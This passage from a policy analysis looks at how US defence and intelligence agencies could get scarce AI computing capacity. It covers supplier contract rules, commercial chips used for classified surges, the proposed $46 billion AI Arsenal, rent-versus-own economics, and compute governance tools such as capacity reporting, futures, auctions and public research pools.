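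The company's lawyer would answer that the word appears alongside "prevent use of" and "disable", which describe actions a supplier takes against a particular system, whereas a queue affects everyone. The rule also concerns what a company is able to do, and any company that runs a shared service can slow down any customer. Read literally, the rule would forbid the department to rely on commercial AI services at all, even though the rest of the memorandum directs agencies to adopt them faster.

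The second reading is more plausible for ordinary delays, but less plausible if a company promised an agency a certain speed and then gave its machines to a customer who paid more. Sending an agency's requests to a smaller model without telling the agency would be the clearest violation, because that changes the system itself. Providers do this to ordinary customers when capacity is short, so the contract should specify whether they may do it to an agency.

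The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the rule as forbidding anyone to disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval". Under that wording, an agency could approve slower service in advance. A contract might set a response time for urgent requests on the agreed model, as a rated order could, and allow delays to everything else. The company would then know when it had broken the rule, and would have less reason to turn military customers away for fear of breaking it.

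Under this penalty, one bad week would probably not matter much, because agencies have to end contracts only over a pattern of conduct. A developer that fell short every month would be at greater risk, even if it were only a subcontractor.

A rule about companies and adversaries does not protect against the government's own decisions, such as the export order that cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5 later that month. The government would have to commit to leaving time in any export order to keep its own users connected.

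### Secret work on commercial chips

These agreements would not help much with classified work as long as it has to stay on separate machines. Major Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed an exception in an April article in The Hill, reposted by QOSHE as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026). The military would run classified work on commercial chips for a limited time during an emergency defined in advance. Software, rather than walls and guards, would control access to the data, and it would erase the data afterwards.

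Carroll's main example is retraining military models after an enemy changes its equipment or tactics. The military may need thousands of chips at once, and commercial machines could shorten the job from weeks to days. If the military bought enough classified machines for such a surge, they would stand idle between crises, and the purchase would raise chip prices for everyone else. Google already protects sensitive but unclassified government data with software controls on shared infrastructure.

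That last point is some evidence that the method works, but not at the level Carroll needs. Secret data attracts more capable spies, and they would try hardest during a war. Commercial data centres have weaker physical security, and foreign nationals may work in them. Carroll concedes that software controls are "not foolproof" but argues that speed may be worth the risk in a fast-moving crisis.

Priority may be agreed in advance for some work. Drone footage of a convoy loses most of its secrecy once the convoy has moved, while an informant's name can get someone killed years later. Retraining a model is also riskier than having it answer a few questions, because retraining brings a large body of secret data to the commercial site at once, and the finished weights may reveal part of it. The military could start with short-lived tactical data and keep anything that identifies people or intelligence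 methods on its own networks. It would have to sort the data in peacetime, since this would be hard to do carefully in the first days of a war.

The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes a safer version, in which the government secures and certifies commercial data centres in peacetime so that they can switch to classified work in a war. Guards, cleared staff and separate network links would be in place before any classified data arrived. This costs more than software alone, and the owner has to accept restrictions on a building that normally serves other customers, but it addresses the strongest objection to Carroll's plan. The department's cloud rules, which DefenseScoop (2026) describes, already set separate standards for secret and top-secret work, so the government could certify a site for secret work only.

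Certification would not make a site safe from attack. Early in the Iran war, Iranian drones and missiles hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. An enemy has more reason to strike a building it knows will run military work, which puts other customers' machines there at risk. An agreement would have to specify who pays if those machines are destroyed. A company with sites in several countries might offer only those in the United States.

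## Can the government solve the problem by buying its own machines?

The government could end its shortage of classified computing by buying its own machines, but this would take years and, while chips are scarce, leave fewer for everyone else. In April 2026 the Department of Defense asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure. All of the money depended on a special budget bill, and there is no sign that Congress had passed one by early December.

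### Adding up the requests

The press reported several sums that spring, some of which overlap. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, split into three budget lines. The largest, $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, is the subject of DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* presents the smallest line as the whole programme.

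| Sum | Purpose | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion | AI Arsenal: secure data centres and their first chips | Special budget bill |
| $4.2 billion | Equipment for the Defense Information Systems Agency | Special budget bill |
| $12.3 billion | Operations of the same agency's AI infrastructure | Special budget bill |
| $9 billion | Chips for the spy agencies | New money from Congress |
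| $800 million | Faster purchases of computing capacity | Money moved from other programmes |

The first three lines add up to the $46 billion. The public record doesn't show whether that total includes the $9 billion for the spy agencies. The department calls its plan a "Joint and Interagency" investment, so the machines could serve the CIA as well as the Army, but the $9 billion was a secret request and may be separate. The two requests therefore total between $46 billion and $55 billion.

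Agencies could spend only the $800 million without waiting for new money from Congress. At the late-November rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips, it would pay for about 117 racks of 72 chips for a year. That is more than five times the 21 racks that might have handled the whole department's reported AI use in the Iran war. The agencies would also need a secure building to put the racks in.

The department wants to use the $29.5 billion to build several hardened data centres at once. All would have to qualify as SCIFs, the US government's term for spaces approved for intelligence secrets, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). The rest of the $46 billion would help pay for regional centres near military commands in the United States and abroad, and for computing containers that troops can take into the field.

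The department plans to put money into facilities that contractors own and operate, as well as machines that the government owns and controls outright. Defence Blog's interpretation of "sovereign" as outright government ownership and control is therefore only partly right.

### How much computing would the AI Arsenal add?

The department has not published a power figure for the AI Arsenal, but its cost gives a rough idea. If a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $c$ billion, the Arsenal's capacity in gigawatts is

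$$P = \frac{29.5}{c}.$$

Anthropic's agreements for 14.8 gigawatts are reportedly worth $517 billion, or about $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the Arsenal would get 0.84 gigawatts. But these are mostly rental contracts, and the owners keep the machines when the contracts end. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that building a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the Arsenal would get 0.5 to 0.6 gigawatts. The lower amount is more likely, because hardened buildings for secret work cost more than commercial ones.

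The Arsenal would be between a quarter and a little under half the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which was 1.9 gigawatts. It would be 3 to 6 percent of the capacity Anthropic has ordered. The government would become a large owner of AI machines but would still have far less capacity than the leading developers.

However, the Arsenal is far larger than the military's reported use would require. A 72-chip rack needs roughly 0.15 to 0.2 megawatts including cooling, so half a gigawatt could power at least 2,500 racks, more than a hundred times the 21 estimated for the Iran war. If the department's use grew tenfold a year, as the number of tokens Google processes has, it would need all 2,500 racks in about two years. The department also wants to train models on some of the machines, and it has to divide the rest among networks that can't share work. The request is therefore not absurd,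 but it is a bet on rapid growth and far exceeds the shortage officials described in 2026.

### What Congress had done by December

The $46 billion was part of $350 billion that the department requested through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 votes. The department requested nothing for the Arsenal in its regular budget. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that the department wanted the money and had deliberately put important priorities in the reconciliation request to have more flexibility in how and when it used it, according to MeriTalk.

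By summer the plan was in trouble. Lackey (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that leading Republican appropriators, who write Congress's spending bills, doubted there would be another reconciliation bill. In late June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, mainly for the Iran war. Lackey complains that the request included no money for the AI software the President had just ordered agencies to adopt. His company sells such software to the military, but his point also applies to the Arsenal. Agencies mostly pay for software from operating budgets, which the war had depleted, so the department could end up with new data centres and too little money to buy models to run in them.

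The regular spending bills moved slowly. The House Appropriations Committee approved its $1.1 trillion defence bill in June by 34 votes to 27, and MeriTalk reported that the fight over reconciliation was still to come. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

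The senators did move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill. Of this, $40.6 billion appears to be for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion is for the Golden Dome missile defence programme and $5.7 billion is for F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else. Even if all of it went to AI infrastructure, at least $33 billion of the $46 billion would still depend on reconciliation.

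The defence authorization act, a separate law, sets policy and spending limits but does not provide the money. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for it, and the House released its own version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) puts the total at $1.141 trillion. The department's full request, including reconciliation, was $1.45 trillion, so the act can cover only a small part of the $350 billion. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), orders a study of how many semiconductors the department needs, though the study would have been more useful before the $46 billion request.

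Meanwhile, the government was funded until 11 December by a stopgap law that blocked new defence production. The Arsenal had received no money in earlier years, so it almost certainly could not have started under that law. Two months into the fiscal year, the department had a plan for data centres but no reported funding to build them.

### The missing roadmap

The computing roadmap that President Trump ordered in his June memorandum was due on 3 September. The science adviser and the budget director were to write it jointly, and the White House also told them to plan a test range where agencies can try out AI systems.

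There is no sign that the White House has published the roadmap. It may exist in secret, since the memorandum did not require publication and ordered a classified annex by the same date. A roadmap would be useful even without new money, because it could show which networks are short of machines, how many requests they turn away, and whether the $9 billion and the $46 billion pay for the same things. But the memorandum makes the new facilities "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they can't be built until Congress funds them.

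### From an appropriation to a working rack

After Congress provides money, the department has to sign contracts, which alone can take a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the department for having committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. At that rate, half of a sum approved in January 2027 would be committed by the end of the year, and most of the construction would remain to be done.

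The builder then needs a site with enough electricity. Gas turbine makers can't quickly raise their output, and a new grid connection needs transformers and often new power lines. The building also needs liquid cooling for the newest chips. Security officials have to approve the building before secret data goes in, and they check the walls, doors and cables as well as the computers. A contractor who installs the cooling before learning the security rules may have to redo it.

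Timing the chip order is difficult too. If the department orders when construction starts, the chips may sit in boxes and lose value. If it waits until the building is nearly ready, it may have to wait behind companies that ordered earlier. Nvidia usually releases a new chip every year, as The Philadelphia Inquirer notes, so a data centre designed in 2027 for that year's chips could open when two newer generations are on sale. The agencies got into trouble because their buildings could not power and cool Grace Blackwell systems, and they could repeat the mistake unless the new buildings have spare power and cooling.

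Paying companies that are already building may be faster. Amazon announced a $50 billion programme in 2025 to expand its government cloud. The military can also offer land. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army asked companies for ideas on data centres and other projects, received 200 proposals and decided to go ahead. By July the department was leasing land on bases to private data-centre companies, according to *'It's just not right'* (Raw Story, 2026), which draws on a Politico report.

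A lease brings the government rent and puts a data centre on a military base, but does not by itself give any agency access to the chips. The tenant can sell all the capacity to private customers unless the lease reserves some for the government. Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reports that the House Appropriations Committee added language to its spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases. That scrutiny is a good opportunity to ask how many server racks each lease would give the military in an emergency.

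### Can the Defense Production Act provide the power?

Title I of the Defense Production Act can help with the electricity supply by letting the department put its order for a turbine or transformer ahead of a commercial one. The department then gets its power sooner, but a town or a private data centre may get its equipment later.

Title III is slower but adds supply. It lets the government lend to manufacturers, buy their products or promise to buy them. A promise to buy could lead a turbine maker to build a new factory even if it fears the boom will end before the factory pays for itself. President Biden made transformers and other grid equipment eligible for this help in June 2022.

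The department wants almost $30 billion for purchases under the Act in fiscal 2027, including $6.4 billion for critical minerals, but this money also depends on reconciliation. The regular House bill has about a tenth as much, over $2.9 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The department's examples include missile parts, metal casting, batteries and chip packaging. Of these, packaging would help most with AI, because it is one of the bottlenecks in making AI chips. Energy for data centres is not the main purpose of the request.

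The department has also requested $1 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in power generation and AI hardware, among many other things. At Huang's prices, $1 billion would pay for about 2 percent of one gigawatt. To expand the power supply significantly, the department would have to use the fund and the Act to attract much larger private investment.

### Who goes without the chips?

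While the supply of chips is fixed, every machine the government buys leaves one fewer for other buyers. An agency with its own machines no longer waits behind private customers to use Claude Mythos, but it first had to bid against Nvidia's other customers for the racks.

A simple model shows the effect on price. Suppose the government buys a share $g$ of the year's chips and private buyers get the rest. Let $e$ be the percentage by which private buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The price then rises by the factor

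$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = (1-g)^{-1/e}.$$

The Arsenal would equal roughly 3 to 7 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, if OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were 10 to 15 percent of the total. Production has grown since then, and the department would probably spread its purchases over several years, so its share of any one year's chips might be 3 percent or less. A 3 percent share would raise the price by about 3 percent if $e$ is 1, or by about 6 percent if private buyers are less sensitive to price and $e$ is 0.5.

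The added cost is small for Anthropic, which can raise money or charge its customers more, but a university or hospital with a fixed budget has to buy fewer machines. A rule can protect a hospital's urgent repair in a queue, whereas chips on the market go to whoever pays most. Moving the competition to the chip market therefore favours the government and the richest companies over small buyers, even though nobody has decided that small buyers matter less.

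The Arsenal request is also far larger than the amount at stake in the April dispute, at about 200 times the $140 million in free usage that the 70 organisations might have received. Buying machines on this scale would displace more private work than admitting the 70 organisations and running the government's jobs first. Its advantages are that the government pays for what it takes and no official picks which company loses.

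Some of the displaced work may never get done. Suppose a developer would keep 1,000 racks busy 80 percent of the time, but an agency would keep them busy only 40 percent because few people have clearance to use them. If the agency buys them, the world loses as much computing as 400 fully used racks provide. The loss is worth accepting if the agency's work is urgent enough or, like most secret intelligence work, could not run on commercial machines.

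Supply can grow over several years, and government orders could help. TSMC hesitates to build plants because it fears they will stand partly empty. A firm ten-year order would reduce that fear, but one large payment in 2027 would not. The Senate Appropriations Committee makes this argument about munitions, warning that one-time money undercuts the "stable signals" companies need before they invest. The argument applies at least as well to chip factories, which also take years to build.

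The government can also displace fewer private buyers by choosing when to buy. In spring 2026 Anthropic was limiting its customers' use at peak hours, but late in the year Nvidia servers were going unsold. An agency that bought those servers would have displaced hardly anyone, whereas buying in spring would have added to the competition, which slow progress in Congress may have spared private buyers. To use such opportunities, a department would need secure buildings with power ready and permission to buy chips when prices are low.

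### When is owning cheaper than renting?

The answer depends mostly on how much the agency uses the machines. Let a rack cost $C$ to buy and install, last $L$ years and cost $M$ a year to run. Renting one around the clock costs $R$ a year. An agency that could rent by the hour would save money by owning once it used the rack for more than the share

$$u^* = \frac{C/L + M}{R}$$

of the time. The following figures assume that a 72-chip rack costs $10 million including its share of the building, in line with Huang's estimate, and $500,000 a year to run. Renting one at the late-November B300 price of $10.85 per chip-hour costs $6.84 million a year.

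| Useful life | Break-even use at the November price | Break-even use at half that price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 37% | 73% |
| 4 years | 44% | 88% |
| 3 years | 56% | never |

An office that works ten hours a day, five days a week, needs its machines for only 30 percent of the week, so it should rent. An intelligence agency that also runs translation or searches through old intercepts at night could easily use its machines more than 44 percent of the time. If rental prices halve, as can happen when newer chips arrive, even that agency may lose money by owning.

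The case for owning is stronger for secret work. An agency usually can't rent a classified rack briefly, so it has to reserve one whether or not it uses it. Over four years, owning the rack would cost about $12 million, while reserving it would cost about $27 million at the November price. A supplier would discount a contract that long, and a secure building would add to the cost of either option. Still, an agency with steady secret work has a good case for owning enough machines to handle it. For rare emergencies, an agreement to borrow commercial machines is far cheaper than keeping thousands of racks idle.

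The department argues for owning its machines on the grounds that it now buys chips in scattered clusters, a practice it calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". Buying together should lower prices, but it shortens waiting times only if agencies can also share the machines. A centre that serves three separate networks still has a separate queue for each. Regional centres and field containers divide the fleet further, but a commander can still use a nearby machine when the satellite link is down.

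### Old machines and borrowed models

Chips lose value quickly. By late 2026 Nvidia's older H100 rented for about a quarter as much as the newer B300. A cloud company buys some new chips every year and moves the old ones to easier work. If the department buys most of its fleet at once, those chips will all age together.

The budget includes little money to replace it. The account that would hold the Arsenal has about $1.2 billion in planned regular funding for 2028 to 2031, 4 percent of the Arsenal's price, and it also pays for unrelated programmes. The department could ask for more later, or the $12.3 billion for operations could cover some upgrades. If neither happens, within a few years the agencies could be back where they were in 2026, with plenty of machines that can't run the newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department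 of War* describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment. Spreading the chip purchases over those years would reduce this risk, though the buildings have to come first.

Owning its machines gives an agency more control. No cloud company can move them to a better-paying customer, cut the agency's service at peak hours or switch it off in a contract dispute. But the government would own only the hardware. Vinh Nguyen's essay with Horowitz describes dependence both on the cloud companies that built the computing and on developers like Anthropic that built the models. The Arsenal addresses only the dependence on cloud companies.

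To run a developer's model on its own machines, the agency still needs the developer's permission, a copy of the weights and regular updates. It should settle these terms before it buys the machines, because a developer that knows the government has $29.5 billion of machines ready to run its model can ask a high price. A contract could let the agency keep running the last version it received if the two have a dispute. That would protect the agency from a sudden loss of service, but not from falling behind as newer models come out.

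A developer may also be slow to bring a new model to government machines. It tests its models first on the hardware most of its customers use, and then has to adapt them to an isolated network that its engineers can't reach remotely. An agency that rents in the commercial cloud can often use a model on the day of its release. Renting is therefore usually better for unclassified work, such as searching open-source software for flaws, even if the government has spare machines.

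Finally, the agencies would have to share the Arsenal. An official told DefenseScoop that the department wants the machines to support AI across the whole federal government, so the NSA could have to wait behind routine Army office work instead of behind a commercial customer such as a bank. Someone would have to rank the agencies' work, charge them for what they use and reserve capacity for emergencies.

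## Can compute governance tools help to share a short supply?

Some compute governance tools can help, mainly by showing whether there is a shortage and whose use is causing it. Compute governance means using computing hardware to observe, allocate or restrict AI activity. Researchers designed most of its tools to find or stop dangerous projects, so they rarely help to decide which of two legitimate customers should go first. In April 2026, a confidential report on Anthropic's capacity could have settled the argument about compute but not the argument about security.

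### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why hardware gives governments a way to control AI. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy data or a model. Sellers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and large clusters are hard to hide.

The paper describes three ways a government can use this hold. Visibility means knowing who has compute and how they use it, for example from a register of chips or reports by cloud companies. Allocation means steering compute towards particular uses or groups, such as public-health research. Enforcement means using the hardware to make people follow a rule, for instance by limiting how many chips they can link together.

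Since 2024, the United States has stopped requiring developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, while the European Union still presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ poses systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule covers inference, which the White House and Anthropic were arguing about in April. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department issued a plan in January 2025 that set chip quotas for many countries, then announced within four months that it would withdraw the plan.

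The US government now uses these tools most in export control, and one of its export rules gives US customers priority over buyers in China. Under the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 or a similar chip to China must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that the exports won't take factory capacity away from chips for US users. Its shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to US customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires supporting data and says it will routinely check it.

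A similar certificate would have been useful in the April dispute. Anthropic could have certified that serving 70 more organisations would not delay its responses to the government beyond an agreed time. Its spokesperson had already said that compute was not a constraint, and a certificate would have added figures and a penalty if the claim proved false. The export rule does not cover American customers, so the government would have needed a contract with Anthropic to get a certificate.

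### Confidential reports on capacity

A developer could report regularly to an official body how many machines can run each model, how heavily loaded they are in the busiest minutes, and how many requests it refuses or answers late. It would also report how much capacity it has reserved and when new machines will arrive. An agency that complains of a shortage would submit its own record of late and failed requests. The body could then compare the two and determine whether other customers were causing the delays.

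A developer that wants more customers may understate how heavily it uses the machines it rents, and an agency that wants the machines to itself may overstate its needs. The cloud companies that own the machines can provide a check, because they bill by the chip-hour and know how many chips the developer rents.

An auditor could also test the chips directly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time is probably busy with something else, and the auditor learns nothing about what that is. Belfield wants to use this to find undeclared training runs, but it could also measure utilisation. If a share $u$ of the chips is busy and the auditor tests $n$ of them at random, the standard error of the estimate is

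$$\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{n}}.$$

With 400 chips and true utilisation of 84 percent, the estimate would fall within about 4 percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20. However, a chip whose memory is full of caches for waiting agents might still respond promptly, and the auditor would wrongly count it as free. A developer could also run pointless jobs to make its chips look busy.

Congress is considering a different kind of reporting duty. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. At 0.15 to 0.2 megawatts per 72-chip rack, the threshold is about 250 to 330 racks, so small operators would be exempt. But an annual environmental report would provide little information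 about the queue for compute. Anthropic rented an entire data centre within weeks of the April dispute, so a figure from the previous year would have been too old to help.

If a body with current figures had existed in April, it could have answered the officials' question within days. If it had found enough capacity for 120 organisations to use Mythos, only the security objection would have remained. If it had found a shortage, it could have calculated how many organisations Anthropic could admit, or how tightly to cap their use. It would also have needed to know where the NSA ran the model, because figures for commercial machines don't measure capacity on a classified network.

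The main drawback is the risk of a leak. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding such data would be an attractive target for commercial and foreign spies. The agencies' figures are sensitive too, because a sudden jump in one agency's use could reveal an operation. The body would therefore need to keep these figures on a classified system and publish, at most, delayed totals.

### Metering and customer checks

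Metering measures how much each customer uses, and identity checks establish who the customer is. Ansari assessed 20 tools for governing inference and found that 15 are based on technology already in commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and tie requests to accounts. Google's cloud service also has a separate monitoring tier, with 60 days of retention, for certain models, including Claude Mythos. The companies can therefore use existing technology to find out which customers are using their computing capacity.

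Token counts alone are not an adequate measure of capacity use, because requests with long contexts need far more capacity per token. A useful meter also has to record context length and how long a customer's cache occupies memory. According to Ansari, providers already count cached tokens and the tokens a model uses for reasoning separately.

Identity checks for cloud customers resemble the ones banks make to prevent money laundering. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them for data centres abroad to stop companies from getting round chip export controls by using the chips remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres must investigate whether people in embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers, according to Johnson's *Commerce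 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, but exempts qualifying US companies that meet reporting requirements.

These checks work less well when companies resell capacity. Amazon can identify Anthropic as its customer but may know nothing about the bank that sends Anthropic a spreadsheet. A heavy user can spread its work over several accounts. A verified name also doesn't show how urgent a request is, since the NSA may send an attack warning and a draft email from the same account.

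Ansari also concludes that none of the 20 tools is adequate against a state that runs a model itself and is determined to cheat. This weakness is serious for arms control but minor for sharing a short supply, because the parties are American companies and agencies with contracts to protect.

In April, Anthropic already knew who all its Mythos users were, so another identity check would have added nothing. It could also measure what they used, but the officials had no reliable way to see the measurements. Metering provides that only if someone outside the company can inspect the results.

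### Spot and forward markets

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for spot and forward markets for compute, according to the text in AGORA, because large cloud companies often demand long contracts that universities and many start-ups can't afford. Buyers on a spot market pay the current price for compute they will use now, while buyers on a forward market agree today on a price for compute they will use later. The plan presented these markets as a way to widen access for small buyers, not as a way to rank customers in a shortage.

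A future is a standardised forward contract that traders can buy and sell on an exchange. The exchange operator CME planned to start trading futures on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. But Campbell reports in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission by then.

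Suppose an agency will need 1,000 B200 chips for 30 days next spring, or 720,000 chip-hours. It buys futures at $F$ = $9.50 an hour. By spring the rental price $S$ has risen to $14. The agency pays the higher rent but receives the difference on its futures, so its cost per hour is

$$S-(S-F)=F.$$

The agency pays $10.08 million in rent, gets $3.24 million back and ends up spending the $6.84 million it had budgeted. This solves a money shortage like the one the Army had in June, but the agency still has to find 1,000 free chips, because a future on a price index pays out only in money. An agency that needs machines on a certain date needs a forward contract in which a supplier promises to deliver them.

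Compute is also harder to price in advance than oil. Traders can buy oil now, store it and deliver it later, so its forward price can't stay far above today's price plus the cost of storage and interest. *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a Chinese report by 杨 on CME's planned compute futures, explains that nothing comparable limits the forward price of compute, because an idle chip-hour is lost. Hedging may therefore be more expensive, and the price may jump just when an emergency raises demand for chips.

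A spot market for chips would have offered some evidence about the cause of the shortage in April. If Anthropic could have rented suitable machines at the going rate within days, the shortage was partly a choice about spending. But Mythos itself would not have been for sale in such a market.

### What an auction would do

An auction sells a fixed amount of capacity to the highest bidders. It needs less information than a central plan, because each bidder works out its own value for the capacity. In the following invented example, a developer sells ten blocks of computing time, and every winner pays the highest losing bid.

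| Bidder | Blocks wanted | Bid per block | Blocks won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4 | $90,000 | 4 |
| Bank | 5 | $60,000 | 5 |
| Software company | 3 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Hospital | 2 | $20,000 | 0 |

The price is $50,000, which is what the software company bid for its second block. The agency gets everything it wants without anyone ordering the developer to turn customers away, and it has to decide whether the work is worth the price.

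The hospital gets nothing, perhaps because it is poor rather than because its work is unimportant. The government could give it a voucher worth $60,000 per block, which would raise its bid to $80,000. The hospital would then win two blocks, while the bank would drop to four and the software company to none. The price would rise to $60,000 per block. The government would pay the hospital's whole bill of $120,000, and the agency would pay $40,000 more for its blocks.

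Bidders can also gain by asking for less than they want. Without the voucher, the bank makes a profit of $10,000 on each of its five blocks, or $50,000 in total, assuming it bids what a block is worth to it. If it asks for only three, there are enough blocks to meet its request and those of the agency and the software company, so the price falls to the hospital's $20,000 and the bank makes $120,000. The developer may conclude from the low price that there is no shortage.

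One remedy from economics is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Without the agency, the other bidders would get blocks worth $490,000 to them. With it, they get blocks worth $350,000 to them, so the agency pays the $140,000 difference. No bidder can gain by misstating its values on its own, but bidders can still collude, and customers may find it hard to accept paying different prices for the same kind of block.

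Cloud companies have some experience with allocating spare capacity by price. Amazon began selling spare machines through continuous bidding in 2009, then switched in 2017 to prices that it adjusts gradually. Users whose bids fell below the going price could lose their machines at short notice, so this arrangement suits batch jobs better than an urgent search for a software flaw.

An auction could have divided scarce Mythos capacity in April, but only among organisations that had passed a security check. The Department of Defense had also blacklisted Anthropic, which made an open bid awkward. Many of the organisations best placed to protect the public, such as water utilities, would have bid the least.

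### Public pools that allocate by application

A public pool owns or borrows machines and gives time on them to applicants with good proposals. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American example. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects since its pilot began in 2024 and has more than 25 private and non-profit partners. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that supercomputer centres in San Diego and Austin would run NAIRR's operations. NSF says it is also setting up regional hubs to give researchers, students and teachers more access to compute.

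Researchers submit proposals to the pilot, and reviewers match approved projects to the machines its partners offer. Because the pilot has not divided these machines into fixed shares, it can adapt as the offers change, but applicants cannot count on any particular amount of compute.

EuroHPC, a joint programme of the European Union and participating countries, uses fixed shares. Under a 2021 EU regulation, the Union's share of time on a large machine is proportional to its share of the cost, up to a limit of half. The countries that pay the rest distribute the remaining time. The Union has half the time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Commercial users may take at most a fifth of the Union's time on any machine, which is a tenth of the total time on LUMI.

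Most EuroHPC users apply through calls for proposals. But if the Union asks, the regulation requires the programme's director to give direct access to work the Union considers essential in an emergency or for its security and defence. This is close to the priority that US officials wanted, but it is set out in advance in a public law and applies to machines that taxpayers helped to buy.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats both pools as commons, resources that a community shares and governs together. They resemble a fishery or an irrigation canal because one user's computing time leaves less for the others. The comparison also suggests that such pools fail when applicants ask for more than they need in case reviewers cut the request, and when some leave part of their allocation unused. Expert review also takes time, which is acceptable for a year-long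 research project but not for a bank that has just learned of an attack.

Neither pool could have helped in April, since neither had Mythos, but their method of choosing users would have been more useful than their machines. Sastry and colleagues suggest subsidising inference for defensive uses of AI, and Anthropic did something similar with its $100 million in free usage. Anthropic could also have asked the 70 organisations how many people depend on their software, whether they had staff to repair the flaws and how much computing they expected to use. A reviewer could then have first admitted the organisations offering the most protection per machine-hour.

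Such a ranking needs agreement on which uses are valuable. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) proposes that scientific, accessibility and reliability-critical work should come before speculative or attention-seeking uses when compute is scarce. Its categories would put a hospital's security scan ahead of an advertising campaign, but they are less helpful for choosing between the hospital and a missile-warning centre, because both do reliability-critical work.

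### Is compute a poor measure here too?

Gupta and Reddie argue that US policy wrongly treats the compute used to build a model as a measure of how dangerous it is. They point to Ukraine's military, which uses modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Chinese developers have also trained strong models on chips that complied with export controls. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small targeting system and cover a large but harmless model.

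The objection is strong against rules that use compute to identify weapons. Sastry and colleagues partly accept it, warning that specialised models can be dangerous with little compute and that their tools would not reliably cover such models.

The objection that compute is a poor measure of danger is much weaker when compute is scarce. A harmless request takes up a rack just as much as a dangerous one does. An official who wants to know whether 70 organisations will delay the NSA needs to measure something very close to machine time, and doesn't have to assume that machine time indicates danger.

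But compute is again a poor measure if officials use it to decide who deserves priority. An agency that uses a thousand racks does not necessarily do more important work than one that uses ten. Giving each customer a share based on past use would reward waste and favour rich companies, much as Gupta and Reddie say current thresholds ration access by capital. Chip-hours also differ in usefulness, and an hour on an older chip, or on the wrong side of a classified network, may be useless to some users.

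They also argue that US controls drifted from preventing harm towards industrial bargaining because nobody had defined the harm. In April, the officials who opposed the Mythos expansion similarly gave no public definition of a shortage, so outsiders could not have known when the shortage ended.

### Who should decide, and how could a customer appeal?

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes how a few companies currently decide who gets access to AI by setting prices, rate limits and conditions of use. They can change these terms faster than a legislature can pass a law, but they answer to shareholders. The paper compares compute with electricity and telephone networks, which governments eventually required to serve customers without discrimination.

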